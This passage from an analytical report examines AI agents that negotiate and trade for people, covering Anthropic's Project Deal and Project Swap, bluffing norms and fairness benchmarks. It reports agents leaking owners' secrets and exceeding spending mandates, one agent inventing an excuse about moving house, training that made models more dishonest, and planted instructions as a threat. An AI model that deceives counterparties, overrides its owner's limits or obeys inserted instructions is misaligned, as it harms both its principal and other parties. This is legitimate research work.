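Liu also tried a software guard that checked agreements and shared documents before they took effect. It eliminated deals beyond the limit and cut other unauthorised acts from 12% to 2%. Leaks remained about as common because the guard did not check messages. A user could therefore rely largely on ordinary software to enforce spending limits, but would still depend on the model to keep secrets.

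### A score for the bicycle buyer's agent

Suppose the bicycle's seller asks the buyer's agent how much the buyer would pay at most and whether he can collect the bicycle on Saturday. The buyer has told the agent to keep his limit of 100 secret and to check with him before discussing his plans.

If the agent reveals the limit, the price rises from 80 to 92, in line with Liu's measurements. If it refuses both questions, the seller may find it too much trouble, and the chance of a deal falls from 90% to 50%. If it asks the buyer about Saturday, it interrupts him, which he would pay 2 to avoid, and there is a 5% chance that somebody else buys the bicycle in the meantime. A score could combine all of this:

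score = gain from the deal − 2 × questions to the buyer − 5 × unauthorised disclosures

The gain is 100 minus the price, or zero if there is no deal. The 5 is a penalty that the tester has to choose. These are the average scores:

| The agent's reply | Price | Chance of a deal | Average gain | Deductions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both questions | 92 | 90% | 7.2 | 10 | −2.8 |
| Refuses both | 80 | 50% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
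| Keeps the limit secret, answers about Saturday without asking | 80 | 90% | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Keeps the limit secret, asks the buyer, then answers about Saturday | 80 | 85% | 17 | 2 | 15 |

Asking scores highest only because of the penalty. If the penalty were less than 3, the agent would score higher by talking about Saturday without permission. The penalty should therefore depend on the principal and the fact revealed. This buyer might pay 1 to keep his Saturday plans private, while Ethan might pay far more to keep his medication private, even though revealing it might not change his bill.

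Penalizing the agent for revealing the buyer's limit arguably counts the same harm twice, since the disclosure has already raised the price. A tester who wants to measure only how much money the buyer lost could drop the penalty, but one who wants to know whether the agent follows instructions should keep it, because the next seller may be better at using the information.

Going over the limit should be scored differently. An agent that pays 101 has a gain of −1, so the formula would barely distinguish it from one that pays 99. Training a model on this score would teach it that the limit is negotiable. Liu's all-or-nothing measure avoids this problem, but it gives zero both to an agent that reveals one detail and to one that reveals everything. A tester can report both the average score and how often the agent broke its mandate.

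### The norms Anthropic is reported to be discussing

Developers also have to decide what mandates should look like outside a test. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this. According to NDTV Profit's summary, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic is considering "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The report describes ideas under discussion, and Anthropic declined to comment.

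One of the ideas is a signed mandate, a document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the report, compares it to a power of attorney. A seller who saw the document would know the agent had authority to buy, which would reduce disputes about unauthorised deals. But if it included the buyer's full instructions, she would also learn that he could pay 100. The document would therefore need a public part, which authorises the agent to buy one bicycle, and a private part with the limit. A buyer who wanted to use Schelling's tactic could put a binding limit of 75 in the public part. The seller would also need a way to check that the buyer had not changed or withdrawn the mandate since signing it.

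Another question is when an agent should go back to its user, and practice so far gives little guidance. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings, the agents never consulted their users once trading had begun. Ethan's three bands are one possible answer. They limit interruptions to cases where he expects to want a say, and a program can check whether the agent complied. They work less well for offers he didn't foresee, such as a lower bill in return for giving up the right to complain. A test should include some unexpected offers, along with routine ones that don't justify an interruption.

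The third issue is how far to trust other agents. According to the French site Clubic, one of the newspaper's sources said that Anthropic wants its agents to be wary of the agent on the other side without becoming paranoid. Too much suspicion can make an agent lose deals. The seven rules in PrincipalBench made Qwen3.5-9B much better at ignoring inserted instructions, but also made it lose more than half of its deals. A test could pair each dishonest counterparty with an honest one that makes the same request for a good reason. An agent that refused both would then score no better than one that trusted both.

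Whoever writes such norms may have their own interests. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that companies may steer agents to favour the company over the user, and that no rules currently require them to disclose these conflicts of interest. It recommends giving developers and deployers of consumer agents a duty of loyalty to users.

### May an agent bluff?

A loyal agent still has to deal with another party, and its principal may want it to do things it shouldn't. *AI Agents and the Law* proposes training agents to be loyal except when that would break the law. This rules out fraud but leaves open many ordinary haggling tactics. The buyer's agent could decline to discuss his limit, claim that he can't go above 80, or invent another seller who wants only 70.

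The case for allowing bluffs is that people expect them. A seller who hears "80 is our maximum" will probably discount it. The buyer might well exaggerate if he haggled for himself, so he could do worse with an agent that never does. Some existing tests allow bluffs to a degree. The seven rules in PrincipalBench forbid an agent to make up facts, but allow it to say a fee is firm if its principal has told it to.

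One argument for honesty is that the seller is a person too, and loyalty to the buyer is a weak excuse for deceiving her. The buyer may also have to answer for what his agent tells her. False claims also make every message less useful. The tenant and landlord could trade a move-in date for a longer lease only if each believed what the other said about their priorities.

Developers have a further reason to prefer honesty, because a model that learns to mislead sellers may mislead other people too. Li and Shi quote Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.7, whose training included practice in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this practice had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It removed the practice for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and "less able to negotiate good deals". Miceli-Barone and colleagues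 similarly found that models trained on their bargaining profits got better deals and became less honest.

Before that training, however, dishonesty did not seem to help. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone. When one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model and still got the smaller share. Better bargainers may gain more from a bluff, so this finding doesn't settle how much an agent loses by being honest.

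A compromise is to let agents keep secrets but not make false claims. If the hospital's agent asked about savings or recent windfalls, Ethan's agent could decline to answer, but it could not claim that he had received nothing. If the answer affected whether Ethan qualified for financial help, a false answer could also be fraud.

The compromise has a weakness. If agents answer "no" whenever their clients have received no windfall, a refusal suggests that the client did receive one. To protect Ethan, agents would have to decline the question for every client, including those who would benefit from answering it. A rule that lets agents decline therefore works best when many agents follow it in the same way.

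Testers also disagree about what counts as a false claim. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give an example of misleading communication from a grocery negotiation, in which a seller whose limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Liu's instructions for judging candour exclude opinions and negotiating positions, so the same remark would probably pass. An honesty score means little unless the tester publishes the rule behind it. A model could lose points under the stricter rule for sales talk that most buyers would ignore. Under the looser rule, a judge might excuse a model that falsely says "my client can't go above 80", treating the claim as a negotiating position.

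## Project Deal and Project Swap: agents trading for real people

In most of the tests described so far, the designers invented the principal and wrote down what that person wanted, as Microsoft did for the simulated users of SocialReasoning-Bench. Anthropic has run two experiments in which agents traded real items on behalf of real people. The agents had to learn from a short conversation what those people wanted.

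The first, Project Deal, ran for a week in December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in April 2026. Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned, minus what they had spent. Before trading began, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions.

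The agents met in a channel on Slack, the office messaging service. Software picked which agent went next at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language, and the people they represented could not step in.

Anthropic ran this market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four runs, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't know which until they had answered a survey about all four.

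More than 500 items were listed in the real market, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Each person took part in about 5.4 deals on average, counting both purchases and sales. Afterwards people brought in and exchanged the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

### What the stronger model gained

Random assignment prevents the bias that could arise if people chose their own models, since those who picked Opus might also have owned better things to sell. Many participants also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with both models. The last column of the table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the estimates and p-values Anthropic published.

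| Measure | Difference when Opus was the agent | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.8 to 3.3 more |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.2 lower to 13.5 higher |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | $0.26 to $5.10 higher |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | $0.48 to $4.42 lower |

The price estimates compare the same item across markets, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. In a simpler comparison of the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A difference of a few dollars is large in a market where the median price was $12 and the average about $20.

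Some of the advantage came from the opening price. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Haiku also sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. In the $65 bicycle sale, the buyer's agent said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent still asked for only about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference.

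One of Anthropic's comparisons probably exaggerates the gap between Opus and Haiku. Items went for $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku, and for $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of having Haiku as the buyer, and the items sold in the two groups were different. The better estimates are also imperfect because agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic notes that if Opus was good at finding promising opportunities, the figures may overstate how much better it haggled.

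A better agent is worth more to its owner when other people have worse ones. If everybody moved from Haiku to Opus, sellers would gain $2.68 per item from their own agents and lose $2.45 to the buyers' agents, so the average price would rise by only 23 cents. The additional deals Opus made might be a more lasting benefit, but some may have come at the expense of Haiku users. The four markets closed 782 deals altogether, with 186 in the real one and an average of about 199 in the other three. Two of those three included Haiku agents, so there is no sign that a market trades more when every agent is strong.

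### Did people notice?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Opus users were about 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also ranked the four sets of goods they would have ended up with. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result.

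Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and did not seem to notice. The survey supports a slightly weaker claim, that any difference in satisfaction was too small for it to detect. Opus users could have been as much as 0.7 points more satisfied without the difference being statistically significant. In the ranking, at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to choose Opus for the preference to be significant. Even if 70% of all users preferred their Opus result, a survey of this size would fail to find a significant preference about half the time.

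The fairness averages are hard to interpret. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, deals favouring an Opus seller and deals favouring an Opus buyer would fall on opposite sides of 4. For example, ratings of 5.5 and 2.5 would average 4, although neither deal was even.

The 11 people who preferred their Haiku result were not necessarily wrong either, because they were comparing goods as well as prices. Someone whose Haiku agent paid $2 too much for a lamp she had wanted for years may be better off than if Opus had got her a bargain on a jigsaw.

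Outside an experiment, a weak agent would be harder to spot. Anthropic's participants could compare four outcomes, while an ordinary customer sees only one. Suppose the prices of comparable items vary with a standard deviation of $10 and a weaker agent costs its user an extra $2.45 on each purchase. The user would need more than 130 purchases through each agent before the difference stood out clearly. A company that handles thousands of negotiations could find the difference quickly if it checked. It could also lose far more if it didn't, because automation repeats the same error in every contract, as Liang and Xu point out about procurement.

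The quality of an agent may come to depend on what its user can pay. According to Clubic, OpenAI reserves its personal agents, called dots, for subscribers to two of its paid plans, and Meta charges people who exceed the free allowance on its agent, Muse. Vaccaro, who worked on the MIT tournament, told the Financial Times that such agents could help people who never had the time or money to hire a negotiator. She also warned that they could reinforce existing advantages if better-off people get the best ones first. People who cannot tell their agent is weak have no reason to complain or switch.

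### Scoring an agent against its owner's ranking

Project Deal showed which model got better prices, but it did not measure how well the agents understood their owners. Anthropic addressed this in Project Swap, published on 24 September 2026. Employees in six offices (201 people, by Clubic's count) each brought in a book to give away. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to find them a summer read.

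Each participant also ranked ten books by how well they matched the participant's interests. Claude ranked the same books based on the conversation, and Anthropic compared the two rankings pair by pair. Suppose, for example, that a participant ranks four books in the order thriller, biography, novel, cookbook. One agent ranks them biography, thriller, cookbook, novel, and another ranks them thriller, novel, cookbook, biography.

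| Pair | Participant prefers | First agent's choice | Second agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller or biography | Thriller | Biography | Thriller |
| Thriller or novel | Thriller | Thriller | Thriller |
| Thriller or cookbook | Thriller | Thriller | Thriller |
| Biography or novel | Biography | Biography | Novel |
| Biography or cookbook | Biography | Biography | Cookbook |
| Novel or cookbook | Novel | Cookbook | Novel |
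| Matches | | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Both agents match the participant on 67% of pairs, but they would choose different books for her. If all four books are available, the first agent pursues her second choice, the biography, while the second pursues her favourite, the thriller. If somebody has already taken the thriller, the first agent correctly pursues the biography, but the second prefers a cookbook.

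Ten books make 45 pairs. Anthropic's agents matched their owners' preferences on 61% of them, or about 27, while guessing would match 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is hard to judge without other comparisons. If most people in the office wanted the same two or three books, an agent could beat guessing by ranking the books by popularity and ignoring the conversation. On the other hand, the score may understate how well the agents did, because people's own rankings are not perfectly consistent. If participants who ranked the books twice agreed with themselves on 85% of pairs, the agents would have covered nearly a third of the distance between guessing and the best anyone could reasonably expect, compared with about a fifth of the distance to a perfect score.

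### Why missing information cost more than poor trading

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners. The 61% figure helps explain why. If an agent made 100 swaps that looked like improvements according to its own ranking, and misjudged them as often as it misjudged the pairs, 61 would leave its owner better off and 39 would leave her worse off.

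| Agent | Swaps made | Better for the owner | Worse for the owner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 61% of pairs, takes every swap | 100 | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| Right on 61% of pairs, misses a fifth of swaps | 80 | 49 | 31 | 18 |
| Right on 80% of pairs, misses a fifth of swaps | 80 | 64 | 16 | 48 |

For the agent in the middle row, perfect trading would add 4 to the difference and better information would add 30. The example probably overstates the harm, because an agent is more likely to confuse two books its owner likes about equally than to mistake her least favourite for her favourite.

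The participants' own rankings let a tester separate the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by poor trading. Suppose that, scored on those rankings, the best possible distribution of books gets 0.90, the distribution that looks best on the agents' rankings gets 0.65, and the distribution the agents actually reach gets 0.60. Missing information then accounts for 0.25 of the shortfall and poor trading for 0.05. A tester who had only the agents' rankings would detect only the smaller loss, from poor trading.

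A single fact about a participant can greatly improve an agent's accuracy. Suppose she has already read two of the ten books and puts them at the bottom of her list. Those two form 16 pairs with the other eight. An agent that doesn't know she has read them might get half of these pairs right by luck. If it asks, it gets all 16 right, and its overall agreement rises from 61% to about 79%. A five-minute conversation about favourite authors might never reveal that she has read them.

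Something similar happened in Project Deal, where one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. The agent did not know what he owned. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had guessed his taste so accurately from such a short interview, but conceded that a person probably would not have bought the snowboard.

The agent could also have avoided buying a second snowboard by checking with its user first. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares three ways for a person and an AI system to share the work of negotiating. An adviser proposes moves and the person decides, a coach criticises moves that the person proposes, and a delegate decides alone. The paper criticises earlier studies of autonomous negotiation for ignoring this choice. Anthropic used delegates in Project Deal and says that it does not recommend deploying agents this way in the real world. Asking for approval of each final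 deal would have meant only five or six messages per person over the whole week.

Owner approval would have helped less in the book market, because an owner can veto a bad swap but can't point out a better available book that her agent dismissed without telling her.

### The model or the instructions?

Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor in Project Swap dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did. Clubic reports that half the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone left with a book. By its figures, ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, and Opus agents scored 0.12 points higher than Haiku agents.

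These scores use Claude's ranking of the books, not the participant's own, so they measure how well an agent obtained the books it predicted its participant would like. A move up Claude's list is a move up the participant's list only about 61% of the time, so the benefit of Opus to participants was probably well below 0.12.

Clubic overstates the result when it concludes that you gain more by choosing a powerful model than by writing careful instructions. Participants did not write the instructions in this comparison, and the two versions differed only in how much the agent should care about other people. The cooperative agents followed their instructions and accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so their slightly lower score was partly what Anthropic had asked for. A user's instructions can also include information about what she wants, and the lack of that information hurt the market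 most.

Project Deal provides a second comparison, based on the participants' own instructions. One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Another was trading with his coworkers and wanted them to think of him as nice, not as a haggler. Claude read all the interviews and judged which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for that, Anthropic put the difference at about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which could also be chance. The differences were probably not this small because agents ignored their instructions. For example, a participant called Rowan asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the act through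 every negotiation.

Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its data support this less strongly than they appear to. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, and items from sellers with Opus were 6.6 points more likely, but neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The estimates for buyers are also consistent with an aggressive buyer saving up to about $3.30 per item, which is more than the estimated saving from having Opus.

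The effect of the instructions is uncertain because of the study's design. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same participant under both models. But no participant had both aggressive and friendly instructions, so estimating their effect requires comparing different people with different belongings, as with the warm and cold entries in the MIT tournament.

### Why other researchers found that the person matters

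The economists Imas, Lee and Misra reached an apparently opposite result in *Agentic Interactions* (2025). They had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold for them, then compared the outcomes with those of people haggling directly in the same setting. According to notes on a talk about the paper, the participants were trading cars.

Imas reports that outcomes varied at least as much when agents bargained as when people did, although giving shy and bold buyers the same software might be expected to make their outcomes more alike. The participants' gender and personality helped to predict the results, even though the agents had no access to this information. Some of the patterns were the reverse of those between human negotiators. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) interprets the finding to mean that prompts carry the differences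 between the people who write them, and so are not neutral instructions.

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas and colleagues call this skill "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it effectively pursues one's own objective. People varied a good deal in this ability, and their individual characteristics predicted who had it. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), describes machine fluency as a possible new source of economic inequality. This inequality would add to the kind that comes from paying for a better model, and users might find it just as hard to notice.

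Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its finding somewhat conflicts with this one, but the two experiments differ in ways that could explain most of the disagreement.

Imas and colleagues' participants wrote their own instructions. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed people and Anthropic built the instructions from their answers. An interviewer can get a price and a preference from someone who would have written only "sell my bike". This should narrow the gap between people who are good at briefing software and people who are not, so machine fluency would influence the result less. If that explanation is right, interviews would partly remedy the inequality that Imas and colleagues describe.

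The studies also measured different things. Anthropic split participants by one trait, whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining, and compared the two groups' average outcomes. Imas and colleagues measured how much outcomes varied between people. Both results can be true of the same data. Suppose two aggressive buyers pay 70 and 90 for identical bicycles, and two friendly buyers pay 72 and 88. Both pairs average 80, so aggression has no effect on the average price, but individual prices differ by as much as 20. Something else in the buyers' instructions might explain that variation.

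One possibility, based on the notes on Imas's talk, is that weak prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while good ones gave the agent detailed instructions. A buyer who writes only "don't pay more than 100" hasn't told the agent what a good result would be. Many of the purchasing agents in SocialReasoning-Bench stayed within a limit of this kind but paid nearly all of it. A limit is still a useful safeguard, but the agent also needs a goal.

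Whether the model matters more than the person also depends on how much the models and the people differ. Ellmo, a company with a commercial interest in how people specify their agents, describes what is evidently the same experiment in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. By its account, all the agents had identical models and objectives, so most of the variation had to come from the people or from chance. Anthropic compared its strongest model with its smallest, which makes the model look important.

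The open market may also have reduced the effect of negotiating style. When two people haggle over a car and neither has another offer, the price can end up almost anywhere between their limits. Rival offers narrow that range. Several buyers bid for the ruby that Opus sold, and a friendly agent would have received the same bids as an aggressive one.

Project Swap's main result fits well with that of Imas and colleagues. Machine fluency is largely the ability to tell an agent what you want, and agents in the book market did worst where they had not learned their users' preferences. Telling an agent to bargain hard seems to matter much less than telling it which books you have already read.

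No one has yet tested both explanations together. Researchers could have each participant write instructions and sit for an interview, then run both briefings on a strong and a weak model against the same counterparties. If outcomes varied less from person to person after the interviews, the method of briefing would explain part of the contrast. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, everyone has the same assigned preferences. This isolates differences in bargaining but removes the differences between people that Imas and colleagues wanted to study.

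### A friendly market with small stakes

Anthropic's participants were volunteers from one AI company, and they probably knew better than most people how to talk to Claude. Their skill may also have varied less than the public's, which would be another reason their instructions made little difference. When Anthropic asked whether they would pay for such an agent, 46% said yes, but this is a poor guide to demand elsewhere because they had volunteered to let an AI model sell their possessions.

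The stakes were low. Anthropic supplied the $100, half the items sold for $12 or less, and in Project Swap people were trading books they wanted to give away. Someone selling a car would probably prepare more carefully, state a firmer limit and check the result against other prices, which could make a weak agent easier to notice. But each mistake would cost more, and the opposing agent might belong to a dealer who had spent months improving it.

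The agents did not face that kind of pressure. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and it lists attempts to extract secrets or plant instructions as risks for real markets. Colleagues who will meet again also have more reason to be pleasant than strangers on a classified ads site. A weaker model that loses $2 or $3 an item among colleagues might lose much more to a professional.

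All the models came from Anthropic, so Opus and Haiku probably share habits from their training, which may make it easier for them to agree. In Liang and Xu's study of supply-chain contracts, the split of the surplus depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was, so a market with several developers' agents could produce gaps that Anthropic could not have observed. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are also a year old, so the gap between them is a poor guide to the gap between a free agent and a paid one at the end of 2026.

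Project Deal's evidence is also statistically limited because it had only two mixed markets, and what happened to one participant affected the others. When an Opus agent bought the ruby-seller's last bargain, a Haiku agent could no longer buy it. Sixty-nine people trading with each other therefore provide less evidence than 69 people in separate experiments. Anthropic re-ran the trading floors many times in Project Swap, which reduces the influence of luck in any one market, but the participants and their preferences stay the same.

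### What satisfaction and prices each leave out

Satisfaction depends on what people know about the alternatives. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent pays 92 and reports that the seller had other offers. The buyer expected to pay up to 100 and doesn't know that the seller would have accepted 60, so he is pleased and gives the agent 6 out of 7 in a survey. He might have given the same score to an agent that paid 75. If Anthropic had relied on its survey alone, it could have concluded that Haiku was as good as Opus.

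Prices leave out things that people care about. The man who wanted to seem nice might be happy to sell something for $10 that a tougher agent could have sold for $12. Scored on price, this sale is a $2 loss, although the agent did what he asked. A participant named Mikaela told her agent it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose the ping-pong balls for $3. All she got from the purchase was the fun of it. Another employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, which led to two people and the dog spending a day together, but there was no price to score.

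Prices can also make a mistake look like a success. If the second snowboard was cheap, it would have counted as a good purchase. While arranging the day with the dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and made up the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The deal went through, so neither a price nor a deal rate would show that an agent had invented facts while speaking for its owner.

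Rankings such as those in Project Swap come closer to what people want, but they give only an order. One participant may love the first book and be indifferent to the other nine, while another likes the top five almost equally. Their rankings look the same, even though losing the first choice would matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other. People also ranked the books before reading the ones they hoped to get, so Anthropic could ask them again at the end of the summer.

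Project Deal's participants ranked their four possible results and rated their satisfaction with them, but these answers don't measure the differences in dollars. Anthropic could also have asked how much extra cash participants would need to accept the Haiku result instead of the Opus one, then carried out a few of those exchanges at random to give people a reason to answer honestly. If a participant asked for $8, that would be the value she put on her loss from having Haiku, the weaker agent. If she would instead have paid $5 to keep the Haiku result, Haiku would have found things she liked better, despite getting worse prices.

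## Deciding for a group, and effects on people outside the deal

Each agent in Project Deal worked for one owner, so it never had to decide whose wishes should come first. An assistant that serves a whole team has to make that decision. If two colleagues want the same meeting room at ten, the assistant has to disappoint one of them, even if it knows exactly what both want.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a priority weight and adds fixed rules about who outranks whom and who may see what. Suppose a room is worth 5 to the head of a team and 8 to a trainee. If the head's wishes count double, the head gets the room by 10 to 8, but if both count equally, the trainee gets it. The benchmark supplies the priorities and tests whether a model follows them. It leaves to future work the harder problem of combining preferences when nobody has set the weights.

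### Three fair ways to share three things

Two housemates, Ana and Ben, are dividing a desk, a lamp and a rug. Ana values them at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben at 35, 40 and 25. The numbers come from an example by Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, in which three common standards give three different answers:

| Standard | Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total |
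|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Desk, rug | Lamp | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Equal shares | Rug | Desk | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Best for the worse-off person | Desk | Lamp, rug | 45 | 65 | 110 |

To make the shares exactly equal, the housemates have to throw away the lamp, which leaves both worse off than in the last row. Nash's formula gives the same answer as maximizing the total, since 80 × 40 is 3,200 and 45 × 65 is 2,925. The housemates could satisfy all three standards if Ana took the desk and the rug and paid Ben 20, leaving each with 60.

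Without money, a benchmark that marked 80 and 40 as the right answer would penalise a model for giving weight to Ben's interests. A designer can avoid this by stating the standard and testing whether the model can apply it, as STEER does in voting questions that name the rule. Or the designer can leave the standard open and report which choices the model tends to make, without calling any of them correct. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) does both, in separate tests.

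### Scheduling from complaints

In the EconEvals scheduling task, a model matches workers to tasks one-to-one. Each worker ranks the tasks, and each task has a ranking of the workers, based for instance on how well they suit it. The model can't see these rankings. It proposes a complete assignment and then learns of a few *blocking pairs*, each a worker and a task that each rank above the other's current match. Suppose Ana has the night shift and Ben has the front desk. If Ana prefers the front desk and would suit it better than Ben, she and the front desk are a blocking pair. An assignment with no blocking pairs is *stable*, and Gale and Shapley proved in 1962 that one always exists.

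The hardest version has 50 workers and 50 tasks. The model gets 100 attempts and sees up to five blocking pairs after each. Its score depends on how many blocking pairs remain at the end, compared with the average for a random assignment. If random assignments average 200 blocking pairs and the model's final assignment has 20, the score is 90%.

On 12 such problems, GPT-5 averaged 90.5%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 86.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45.7% and GPT-4o 3.2%. The weaker models often proposed assignments that contained a blocking pair they had already seen. GPT-4.1 wrote about the hidden preferences in its notes as often as GPT-5 did, but it worked out shorter stretches of each ranking and scored 10.9%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may have little room to improve on problems of this size, though the designers can generate larger problems.

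Stability is a clear standard, but sometimes more than one assignment meets it, and each favours a different side. Suppose Ana wants the front desk and Ben wants the night shift, but Ben would be better at the front desk and Ana at night. Giving both workers the job they want is stable because neither would agree to move. Assigning them to the jobs they would do better is also stable, since the employer has no better candidate for either job. Both assignments score 100%, so the test can't show whether a model favours the staff or the employer.

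### Measuring a model's own leaning

The other test, which Fish and colleagues call a *litmus test*, has no right answer. A model assigns tasks to four workers who bring in revenue of 1, 7, 13 and 19 per unit of work. Their pay depends only on the size of their tasks. The model is told to raise the company's revenue and to reduce differences in total pay, but not which goal matters more.

Suppose tasks of size 10, 20, 30 and 40 arrive every day for four days. The model could always give the biggest task to the most productive worker, or it could rotate the tasks:

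| Policy | Company revenue | Pay of the four workers |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest task to the most productive worker | 5,200 | 40, 80, 120, 160 |
| Rotation | 4,000 | 100 each |

Rotation costs this company 23% of its revenue. In the actual 30-round test, equal pay costs about 30%. A model that maximises revenue scores 1, one that equalises pay scores 0, and one halfway between the two scores 0.5.

Fifteen of the 16 models leaned towards equality, with average scores from 0.00 for GPT-4.1 to 0.33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 0.23 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.01. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the exception, at 0.69. A company that let a model choose its pay policy could therefore get a very different policy by switching supplier.

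Some averages hide large differences between runs. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.19, but each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so a company that used it might get near-equal pay one month and close to maximum revenue the next. Fish and colleagues publish a reliability score that shows this inconsistency. They also publish a competency score, for which the model has to pursue each goal separately.

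The competency score helps show whether a main score near 0 reflects a preference for equality or random assignment. The main score combines revenue and the pay gap in their raw units, and revenue largely determines the result because its numbers are much larger. Random assignment brings in about as much revenue on average as rotation, so a model that assigned tasks at random would score close to 0 and appear to strongly favor equality, even though its workers' pay would differ. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro had competency scores of at least 0.90, so they are unlikely to have assigned tasks at random.

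Fish and colleagues also found that Americans tended to rate a developer's models as more slanted towards the Democratic Party when those models leaned more towards equality. This suggests the test measures something broader than how models assign tasks, but the comparison covers only four companies.

### When one score combines skill and values

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how models lean. In the test, a model hands out questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models that stand in for members of a community. Each question counts as a job opportunity, so a recipient who gets more questions is better off. Efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to their cost, and fairness is how evenly the model spreads the questions. The overall score is the product of the two.

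The score multiplies fairness by efficiency, so it treats a 10% increase in either as equally valuable. A community that cared mainly about fairness would rank the models differently. A version of DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the 20 models, at 30.1, and GPT-5 scored lowest, at 18.0.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put group output ahead of equality. The models did spread the questions much less evenly than random assignment, with fairness scores between 0.42 and 0.64 compared with 0.82. But no model scored above 70 on efficiency, while a simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best record so far scored 122. Only five models beat random assignment overall, and a rule that gave each question to whoever had received the fewest beat every model. The models may have preferred output to equality but lacked the skill to find the best recipients.

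GPT-4.1 equalised pay almost perfectly in EconEvals, but its fairness score here was only 0.48. Its instructions in EconEvals were explicitly to reduce pay differences among workers, which may explain some of the contrast. Testing a model on something close to the real job would give users a better idea of how it will divide work.

### Models compared with people

A group might reasonably want an agent that divides things as people would. Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024 on problems that people had answered in a 2007 study. In one problem, 33% of people proposed the exactly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did.

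But when the researchers let the models choose from a menu of divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the equal one more than 80% of the time on the same problem. The models' explanations suggest why they had not found it themselves. When they had to come up with a division, they handed out the items one by one to people who valued them highly, which tends to raise the total but seldom produces equal shares.

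They also made little use of money. In one problem, a small sum of money could even out the shares, and 55% of people found the division that did so. GPT-4o found it 8% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

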